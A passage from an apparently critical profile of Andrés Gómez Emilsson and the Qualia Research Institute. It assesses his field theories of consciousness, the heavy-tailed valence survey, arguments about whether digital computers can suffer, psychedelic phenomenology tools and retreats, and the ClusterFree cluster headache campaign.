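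The paper's physics needs more work. A closed line, like a rubber band, doesn't seal off a space the way a closed surface does. Electromagnetic waves also normally pass straight through one another, so it is unclear what would keep energy out of a pocket. The claim about observers is doubtful too, because motion changes how a field divides into electric and magnetic parts, and a loop that closes for one observer may not close for another. The paper's examples of knotted fields come from optics and other branches of physics, and it cites no closed pocket found in a brain. The last stage of the test is also weak because a pulse strong enough to break up a field would probably disturb the neurons as well, so a functionalist would predict the same collapse.

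Gómez Emilsson and Percy say that their solution works only if fields solve the binding problem. The paper appeared in a collection devoted to theories on which they do. In the collection's editorial, *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024) welcomed it as "a novel perspective", but several of the editors had field theories of their own. Peer review in such a collection tests the starting assumption less well than the argument built on it.

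### How much worse is the worst pain?

Even a correct count of minds would not measure suffering, since one mind may suffer far more than another. Gómez Emilsson had argued on his blog that scales of pleasure and pain are logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the intensity. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) turned this into a claim that surveys could test, namely that the strongest pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest and are common enough to matter. They contrasted it with "constrained valence", the view that the strongest feelings are at most about ten times as intense as the mildest, or that anything stronger is too rare to count. They think people who average scores on a scale from 0 to 10 often assume constrained valence without noticing.

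Their evidence came from a survey that QRI ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It drew 110 responses at $1.75 each, and removing likely bots left 97. Respondents described their most intense pains and pleasures and scored them from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. They then said how many times more intense the top experience was than the second most intense.

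The median answer was two for both pain and pleasure. In the stricter sample of 77, at least three-quarters gave 1.5 or more. Seven doublings multiply an intensity by 128, so the authors reasoned that a few steps of this size would cover the whole hundredfold range. Most people also gave a bigger ratio than their own scores implied (86% for pain and 88% for pleasure). Someone who scores two pains at 10 and 8 implies a ratio of 1.25, but may still say the worse one was twice as bad.

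Gómez Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The intensities came either from a normal distribution, where extremes are rare, or from a lognormal one, where they are more common. The lognormal version matched the survey better almost everywhere.

These results are suggestive at best. "Twice as bad" may just mean "much worse", and people who like large round numbers would produce a long tail whatever they had felt. The simulation doesn't remove this doubt, because Gómez Emilsson and Percy rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which compares their shapes but not their sizes. Extending the finding from the top two experiences to the whole range also assumes that similar gaps continue all the way down, and the survey did not ask about mild experiences. However, they made several choices that worked against their hypothesis, such as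 leaving out people who gave ratios of 100 or more.

In a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve well-being, 56% of participants said they used a 0–10 scale in even steps. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy try to reconcile this with their own results by proposing that the scale has a "kink", where the steps are roughly even up to 8 or 9 and people fit everything worse into what is left. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings by letting insects sting him, gave an example of a steeper scale when he suggested that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten of those equal one bullet ant sting.

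A sceptic may say that "100 times" depends on the choice of unit. Gómez Emilsson and Percy answer with a thought experiment in which a person's pain rises by tiny amounts and she reports each increase she notices. The number of reports doesn't depend on a unit of pain. But it measures how many levels of pain she can tell apart, which need not match how much worse the pain gets.

The most promising test they propose is to ask people how many pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to get one more day as good as their best. Nobody would have to put a number on a feeling, but the answers would mix intensity with duration. If the hypothesis is correct, average pain scores understate how bad the worst conditions are, and health systems should give those conditions more weight.

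### The argument about computers

Gómez Emilsson stated his conclusion about machines in a 2022 essay: digital computers will stay unconscious until they use physical fields to unify information. The case for it, with the step to suffering made explicit, runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can suffer only if it has a unified experience and not just many separate scraps.
2. The unity must be a fact about the system itself, not a pattern that an observer picks out.
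3. A digital computer is made of separate switches that respond only to their own inputs, and nothing joins them into one thing.
4. Fields can join separate activities and put a boundary round them, and brains use fields in this way.
5. So a digital computer, as now built, has no unified experience and cannot suffer, however well it imitates someone who does.

These arguments leave open the possibility of artificial minds, including ones in silicon. A machine that used fields in the right way might qualify. The forum's summary of *Costs of Embodiment*, by Gómez Emilsson, lists hybrids of biological and artificial systems and the replication of electromagnetic fields as research topics.

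The argument also leaves open whether anything inside a present-day computer feels. Chips produce electromagnetic fields, and on the 2023 theory any closed pocket in those fields would have an experience. *If digital computers are conscious*, a post on a related view, allows that the hardware may be conscious but adds that its design prevents holistic behaviour for the sake of reliability. On this account, a chatbot's complaints would not be evidence of what its chips feel. To say that a computer "cannot suffer", Gómez Emilsson must also assume that these pockets are too slight to suffer.

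The third premise is vulnerable because the same reasoning seems to count against fields. In a later post, *Fixed buckets can't phenomenally bind*, Gómez Emilsson defends it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Five cells can form a "glider", a pattern that moves across the grid. He says the glider is only a description, since the individual cells account for everything it does, just as two meshing gears are still two gears. But a field also changes at each point according to conditions at and around that point. Gómez Emilsson and Percy accept this in the boundary paper, and use a traffic jam to show how purely local interactions can form a structure that constrains its parts. If a jam is real enough to slow the cars, it's hard to see why a glider or a running program isn't real enough to count.

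The second premise also has support from Lerchner (2026), who argued in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process, because it needs someone with experience to divide continuous physics into meaningful states. A functionalist can reply with a point from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which a reader raised in response to *Abandoning functionalism*. Someone who wants to read a chess move in a waterfall will probably have to do the chess calculation themselves. They don't have to do that to read a chess computer's move, so some interpretations fit a machine much better than others.

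Simulating a whole brain, including its fields, raises a harder question. If the simulation were accurate enough to predict what the brain would do, it would talk about its experience too, as a commenter on *If digital computers are conscious* pointed out. Another commenter, responding to *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, argued that if the same functional processes led both the brain and the simulation to believe they were conscious, it would be a surprising coincidence for the brain to be right and the simulation wrong.

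Gómez Emilsson replied to a similar question that such a simulation would slow down as the unified region grew and would need extra memory for half-finished steps. He added that it would resemble a brain only to an observer who knew which steps to ignore. The extra time and memory may explain why evolution favored fields over switches. They don't explain why a slow simulation would feel nothing, and the point about the observer repeats the second premise. His argument is a good reason not to take a machine's words as proof of feeling, but it doesn't show that present computers cannot suffer.

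### Allies, and the work since 2023

Other researchers doubt digital consciousness for reasons that don't involve fields. Bennett's reason, in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, is that most artificial systems update their parts in sequence, while a moment of experience feels simultaneous. In 2026 Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi also questioned whether silicon AI could be conscious, in a *Nature* article that the neuroscientist Steve Fleming criticised. Gómez Emilsson can't simply count them as support for his own argument, because Tononi originated integrated information theory, which is one of the slicing paper's targets.

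*Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, 2025), their next joint paper, also examined the theory and appeared in the journal *Entropy*. It granted that the theory has a distinctive answer to the binding problem, which is that the parts of a brain with the most integrated information form a single entity, and this entity is the subject of experience. But brain activity constantly changes, so a separate region might overtake the first. Either the person stays with the first region, in which case a human mind is not always the largest one in its own brain, or the person jumps instantly across a gap to the new region. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson called this the "dynamic entity evolution problem" and offered the theory's defenders several possible responses, including the view that no self lasts from one moment to the next. By then Percy was no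 longer an outside partner, since the publisher's page lists him under QRI as well as Derby.

In October 2026 the two men spoke in Copenhagen at Models of Consciousness, an annual conference on mathematical approaches to the subject. They presented work on making the boundary proposal precise, which they develop in a chapter then forthcoming in a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* collection edited by David Skrbina and Tam Hunt. Qualia Computing gives the five steps that they want any such theory to complete:

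1. Name the physical material and the mathematics that represents it.
2. Say how it changes over time.
3. Say which transformations leave the relevant structure intact.
4. Construct the segments.
5. Explain what each segment means for experience.

The third step should require answering whether a closed loop stays closed for every observer. Gómez Emilsson and Percy still think topology is promising, but they now describe the deeper challenge as explaining how physical activity spread over space can be one experience with causal power. That has led them to consider nonclassical physics, where Pearce had been looking for an answer for years.

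## President of the institute and public speaker

Gómez Emilsson is now QRI's president, according to ClusterFree's *Today we’re announcing a new cluster headache advocacy and research initiative* (2025), the launch notice of a campaign that QRI hosts. He was already "presidente y co-fundador" in an invitation from the summer of 2024, included in Qualia Computing's *QRI Meetup in Mexico City*. Podcasters often use other titles. Danny Goler introduces him as co-founder and director of research, and TOE's *The Science of New States of Consciousness* (2025) calls him simply the director. He probably didn't change jobs between these introductions. He was already co-director of research with Johnson in 2020, and *Andrés Goméz Emilsson on Psychedelic Computer Science & The Mathematics of Consciousness*, an episode of the podcast Future Fossils, gives him both titles at once.

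### People and money

QRI's *Building a New Science of Consciousness* describes the institute as a "consciousness think tank", where introspective people explore unusual states together and compare notes before the details fade. Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed* (2025) describes who was working on what at the end of that year. Alfredo Parra ran ClusterFree, and Chris Percy ran a website about computational functionalism, with a quiz for people unsure of their position on it. A researcher who publishes as Cube Flipper was modelling psychedelic experience with ideas from optics. Emil Hall, Taru Hirvonen and an artist known as Symmetric Vision worked on the software. The post does not mention an executive director, the position Zuckerman took in 2020.

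It accompanied an appeal for $1.5 million to pay for the 2026 research programme, which QRI presented in San Francisco on 20 November 2025. QRI had sought the same sum in 2021, but to cover two years. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, told the audience that QRI deserved at least a million dollars a year and marvelled at how small its budget was. Presumably it had much less than that.

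QRI raises some of its money in small amounts, by selling scents and suggesting a donation at some of its meetups. Gómez Emilsson also takes commissions. In Qualia Computing's *Steelmanning the Reptilians (and Still Not Buying the Lore)*, he explains that a reader helped fund QRI by paying him to make the fairest possible case that reptilian beings exist.

In return for the $1.5 million, QRI promised technologies to ease pain and peer-reviewed papers on its main lines of research. It also said it was incubating startups and working on AI alignment. Most of its publications since then concern a method for measuring altered states.

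### Turning an experience into settings

People who can't describe a visual effect may still recognise it on a screen. QRI has built a method on this, which it calls Parametrized Dynamic Phenomenology. Gómez Emilsson set out four steps in a workshop application of December 2025, which he later posted on Qualia Computing:

1. Store a picture or another stimulus as data.
2. Change the data over time with a formula that has adjustable settings.
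3. Turn the result into a picture of what someone might experience.
4. Find the settings that best match each state of consciousness.

His standard example is the Tracer Tool, which shows a moving blue ball. People who have taken a psychedelic and seen moving objects leave trails adjust the ball's trail until it matches what they saw, then submit the settings. He reports that on DMT the trails flicker about 30 times a second and alternate between a colour and its opposite, so the blue ball leaves a trail of blue and yellow. On LSD or psilocybin, the trails flicker about 15 times a second. On 5-MeO-DMT, a related drug with very different effects, the trail is solid blue.

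A newer tool, the Oscilleditor, lays a grid of oscillators over a photograph. Each one repeats a cycle, and its neighbours affect its timing. The standard equation for such a system is dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ K(dᵢⱼ) sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), where θ is an oscillator's place in its cycle, ω is its natural speed and d is the distance between two oscillators. The user adjusts the function K, called the "coupling kernel". Two oscillators drift towards the same point in the cycle where K is positive and towards opposite points where it is negative.

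A small change to K can produce a very different pattern. If K is positive everywhere, large patches of the grid synchronise. If it is negative for immediate neighbours and positive for the next ones along, each oscillator settles into the opposite phase to the one beside it and in step with the one after that, forming a checkerboard. Gómez Emilsson thinks the first kernel describes 5-MeO-DMT and the second DMT. He also thinks the same change acts throughout the nervous system, with different effects in different parts. If he is right, one rule would replace the four basic effects he proposed in 2016, and it would cover bodily sensations as well as visual ones.

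QRI tested part of this in 2025 by showing Oscilleditor animations to more than 200 experienced psychedelic users, who rated how "LSD-like", "DMT-like" and so on each one looked. The researchers then identified which settings predicted the ratings. The study covered seven drugs and two kinds of meditation, and Gómez Emilsson says a few features are enough to tell which drug's effects an animation resembles. He calls the results preliminary but very promising.

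Experienced users broadly agree about what DMT is supposed to look like. That agreement could come from what they saw on the drug, but it could also come from the conventions of psychedelic art or from QRI's simulations, which its followers have been looking at for years. In a harder test, people would reproduce what they had seen without knowing which drug they had taken, and an analyst would then try to identify the drug from their settings.

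Gómez Emilsson hopes the method will also reveal what kind of computer the brain is. He reasons that if a computer made of water waves were overdriven, its errors would look like splashes and foam. Experienced DMT users tell him that simulations of nonlinear optics, in which light changes the behaviour of the material it passes through, look uniquely accurate. He accepts that a conventional neural network could learn to imitate such effects, but sees no reason that one trained on ordinary scenes would produce them when overexcited.

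Mathematicians including Paul Bressloff and Jack Cowan derived many of the common geometric hallucinations from the way cells in the visual cortex excite and inhibit one another. QRI has published a simulation by Hall that extends their work. Very different materials can obey similar equations, so a pattern that looks optical is weak evidence that an optical process produced it.

### Eight weeks in Tepoztlán

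QRI does its most ambitious work at retreats, under the name High Energy Awareness Research Team, or HEART. It ran two in 2023, one in Brazil and one in Canada. In Brazil the organisers filled a house with laptops running experiments, and participants on ayahuasca wandered between them and stayed with whatever seemed interesting. Gómez Emilsson says the group tried about a hundred approaches in an hour this way but collected little data on any of them.

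The third retreat took place in Tepoztlán, Mexico, in the summer of 2026. It compared 5-MeO-DMT with the jhānas, eight successive states of deep absorption that Buddhist meditators have described for more than two thousand years. Each jhāna is simpler than the last, and the eighth leaves almost nothing to notice. Advanced meditators had told Gómez Emilsson that 5-MeO-DMT threw them from one jhāna to another.

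He had wanted to make this comparison for years because both kinds of state are usually very pleasant and contain little information. He compares studying them to purifying a metal before measuring the light it gives off. These states are also an obvious place to test the Symmetry Theory of Valence, since the structure of an experience should be easier to write down when the experience has hardly anything in it.

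*2026 Retreat*, QRI's plan for the event, set aside eight weeks, from 4 May to 28 June, for a changing, invitation-only group of 8 to 15 people at a time. About 25 people took part in total. They spent three weeks preparing methods and then meditated in silence for about ten days. The week with 5-MeO-DMT came later, although the plan lists it only as "Meditation Week". Gómez Emilsson describes QRI's psychedelic retreats as legal.

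Participants rated animations by how closely they resembled each jhāna, or each level of the drug's effect, that they had recently experienced. Two advanced meditators interviewed them to judge which jhānas they had reached. *The Jhana Visualization Competition 2026* (Gómez-Emilsson and Meyer, 2026) had announced a contest in March, with prizes for the most accurate picture of each state, and the participants judged the entries. They invented further methods as they went along, including questionnaires and perceptual tasks. Gómez Emilsson called this a "throw everything at the wall and see what sticks" effort and said that some of the methods did not work.

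Between late August and early October, QRI published mostly essays, interviews and simulations. In one of the more useful reports, Sasha Putilin found that 5-MeO-DMT sometimes cancels the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger when surrounded by small circles than by large ones. Another laboratory could check this, because the two circles are the same size. The same collection includes ten models of the jhānas, drawn from field equations, set theory and other branches of mathematics. They are meant to complement one another, but their number also suggests that the data have not yet ruled out many models.

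The main product of the retreat was supposed to be a paper on coupling kernels. In October Gómez Emilsson said that a more academic analysis would follow in a second batch of publications, and as much of the data as possible in a third. Until then, outsiders can't check how well the animations matched the states or how much the raters disagreed.

The design has problems that more data won't fix. Gómez Emilsson describes the participants as big supporters of QRI. Many knew its theories, and some had helped to develop them. After living together for weeks, they were bound to pick up one another's vocabulary, so their agreement with each other counts for less than it would among strangers. Everyone who did both parts meditated first, so the drug's effect is hard to separate from the meditation's. When a group tries dozens of methods and keeps the striking results, some will be flukes. At the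 usual statistical threshold, a hundred tests of effects that don't exist would produce about five apparent discoveries.

Balázs Szigeti, a QRI supporter who spoke at the 2025 fundraiser, worked on a study that showed how much expectation can matter. Members of the public arranged their own placebo controls while taking very small amounts of psychedelics, and the drugs did no better than the placebos. A strong psychedelic is much harder to disguise, but QRI could at least keep whoever analyses the ratings from knowing which state each set describes.

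Other studies have used tighter designs to address similar questions. BIAL Foundation's *What happens when meditation intersects with psychedelics* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Milan Scheidegger's team at a three-day mindfulness retreat, where half of the experienced meditators received a preparation containing DMT. The researchers concluded that meditation with and without the drug had a common foundation but differed in intensity and focus. *Neural effects and phenomenology of nondual meditation and 5-MeO-DMT* compared meditation, a placebo and the drug in a single Tibetan Buddhist lama. Gómez Emilsson counts this as one of the two closest precedents for his study, and says that both have co-authors who took part in the retreat he studied. Neither covers the eight jhānas one by one, so he is probably right that the comparison is new. His retreat makes sense as a way of finding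 ideas worth testing, but those ideas still need to be tested separately.

### ClusterFree

Gómez Emilsson's most practical project is ClusterFree, a campaign about cluster headache, which many patients and doctors consider the most painful condition there is. ClusterFree reports that patients rate the pain well above that of childbirth, kidney stones and gunshot wounds, and that about half have contemplated suicide. Roughly three million adults have cluster headaches each year. Inhaled oxygen and drugs called triptans help many of them, but in 2019 only 47% of patients in the European Union had unrestricted access to standard treatments.

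Parra leads ClusterFree, and Gómez Emilsson is a co-founder and adviser who writes some of its appeals. The directors of Clusterbusters, a patients' group, and OPIS, a group that works to prevent intense suffering, also advise it. The campaign began in November 2025 with an open letter to the world's governments and 11 more to particular countries, asking them to ease restrictions so that patients could legally treat their pain with psychedelics. The philosopher Peter Singer, Scott Alexander and David Pearce were among those who signed. By December, 663 people from 45 countries, including 175 patients, had signed the global letter, according to ClusterFree (2025). The campaign had hoped for at least 2,000 signatures by the end of the year.

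It has since broadened its work to include publishing free guides to existing treatments, including oxygen, supporting research into new ones, and trying to get the condition into programmes that give patients early access to unapproved medicines. The change is sensible because better access to oxygen doesn't depend on any government changing its drug laws.

The case for psychedelics rests heavily on patients' testimony, some of which describes attacks stopping within seconds. In the comments on *The best treatment for the most painful medical condition is*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one reader called such stories impressive but said medicine was full of them, and asked for a trial. Another reported being slightly less inclined to back the campaign because its supporters were so certain. When an attack that normally lasts for hours stops in seconds, it is unlikely to be a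 coincidence. Claims that the drugs *prevent* attacks are easier to doubt without a control group, because the headaches often come in bouts that end by themselves.

The campaign follows from the paper on heavy-tailed valence. If that hypothesis is right, a fairly small group of patients may account for a large share of all human suffering. In *12+ Reasons to Donate to ClusterFree*, Gómez Emilsson gives the logarithmic scale as his second reason and urges readers to make cluster headache their first priority for giving. These patients deserve treatment regardless of any theory of pain scales, but the theory matters for the stronger claim that donors should choose them over people with malaria or depression. The evidence for the theory is still only suggestive.

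### Finding the others

Gómez Emilsson posts short remarks on X as @algekalipso and long theoretical essays on his blog, Qualia Computing. In December 2025 he began writing on Substack, at first once a day, for ideas he considered too important to leave on X but "not incomprehensible and meandering enough" for the blog. He has reached his largest audience on YouTube, where his lecture on DMT passed a million views. He is also a frequent podcast guest, and his conversation on TOE (Theories of Everything) in February 2025 lasted almost three hours.

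He speaks at both psychedelic gatherings and academic meetings. In 2023 he was due to speak at PhilaDelic about "neural annealing", the theory that the mind, like metal, can release stress when it heats up and cools down in the right way. More than 250 people attended the Copenhagen conference where he spoke with Percy, and he gave a separate talk there on the Tepoztlán retreat. He tries to hold a QRI meetup whenever he visits a new country, and asks guests to bring an experience to share, such as a perfume, a poem or a strange sweet.

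A contest in psychedelic cryptography drew the most press attention. QRI invited artists to make videos with hidden messages that people on psychedelics could read more easily than sober people. Gómez-Emilsson (2023) explained in *Non-Ordinary States of Consciousness Contest* that judges from QRI's network scored each entry from 0 to 10 on three criteria, including how well it separated the two groups. Vice reported the results and described QRI as a Californian nonprofit backed by technology investors and experts.

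QRI called the outcome the first clear demonstration that psychedelic states have a real computational advantage in perception. A programmer who discussed the contest online found a simpler explanation. One video became readable to a sober viewer at two and a half times normal speed, and at four times it looked almost like a still image. Psychedelics make images linger, so fragments that appear one after another combine into a whole, and speeding up the video has the same effect. The contest showed that a drug can help with a carefully chosen task, but a long camera exposure would also help with that task, and lingering images would interfere with most others.

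Outside opinion of QRI tends to mix admiration with bafflement. At the 2025 fundraiser, Scott Alexander said that understanding consciousness takes people who are brilliant, erudite, focused and "extremely crazy", and that QRI was all of these. He also told its researchers that their work was useless unless they got it to people who could use it. Szigeti called QRI a "weird, eclectic, outside-the-system thing" and wasn't sure where it was going, though he expected it to be somewhere good. Percy said that Gómez Emilsson has one or two big ideas a month and that QRI has an enormous backlog of ideas that still need someone to develop them. He meant this as praise, but it is also a fair explanation of why so little of the work has been conclusively tested. All three were speaking at a fundraiser, and Alexander and Percy have formal ties to QRI.

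Journalists have been more neutral. Asterisk's *Manufacturing Bliss* describes QRI as a network of researchers and reports that Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher and experienced meditator, first heard of the jhānas through QRI. Spreading interest in these states among people in technology may be one of QRI's larger effects so far, and this effect does not depend on its theories being true.

### Which minds will count

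In his public comments on AI, Gómez Emilsson often returns to the question of who can feel. In his talk for Future Day 2026, he argued that the theory of consciousness that prevails may determine which beings count morally, so the science should not wait. If functionalism prevails, people may come to treat vast numbers of programs as beings with interests and might give up a great deal for their sake, whereas under his own view those programs have no moral standing, even if they produce moving pleas. A mistake in either direction could be enormous, and might be hard to undo once laws and industries depended on it.

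He describes history as a struggle between consciousness and replicators, which are things that spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not anyone is better off. The worry fits this view, on which the replicators would have won if the future were full of successful machines that felt nothing.

He also thinks a moral theory that adds up welfare needs a way to tell where one mind ends and the next begins. An essay reproduced on Qualia Computing quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, a functionalist who thinks every part of the universe may be conscious to some degree. Tomasik asks whether a country, a street or a household would then have a mind of its own, and whether a corporate merger would reduce the number of minds. He concludes that the boundaries are artificial. Gómez Emilsson takes this as a reason to reject functionalism and look for boundaries in physics. Tomasik's answer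 is uncomfortable, but the definite number of minds that such a theory requires may not exist.

A sceptic in *Qualia Research Institute history and 2021 strategy* raised a related doubt. He wrote that research might lead people to agree on ethical questions they now dispute, but that this would not make the resulting definition of experience an objective fact like a new piece of physics.

This doubt becomes more serious when there is a deadline. People may accept a theory because the evidence favours it, because it suits the companies that build AI, or because they have grown fond of their chatbots. At present, evidence is the least likely of these to decide the matter, since every test of consciousness relies at some point on what a subject says or does, and the dispute is over whether a machine's words and behaviour reveal any feeling. Even the experiment that Gómez Emilsson and Percy propose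 for their own theory would not persuade a functionalist. A race to settle the question could therefore entrench the error he fears and give it scientific authority.

He can fairly reply that governments and companies will make these decisions anyway, and will make them worse without the research. That is a good reason to fund it now, including work by people who think he is wrong, but not to settle on one theory early. Until someone finds a test that both sides accept, it would be safer to give some weight to several theories and to avoid building huge numbers of machines whose moral status depends on which one is true.
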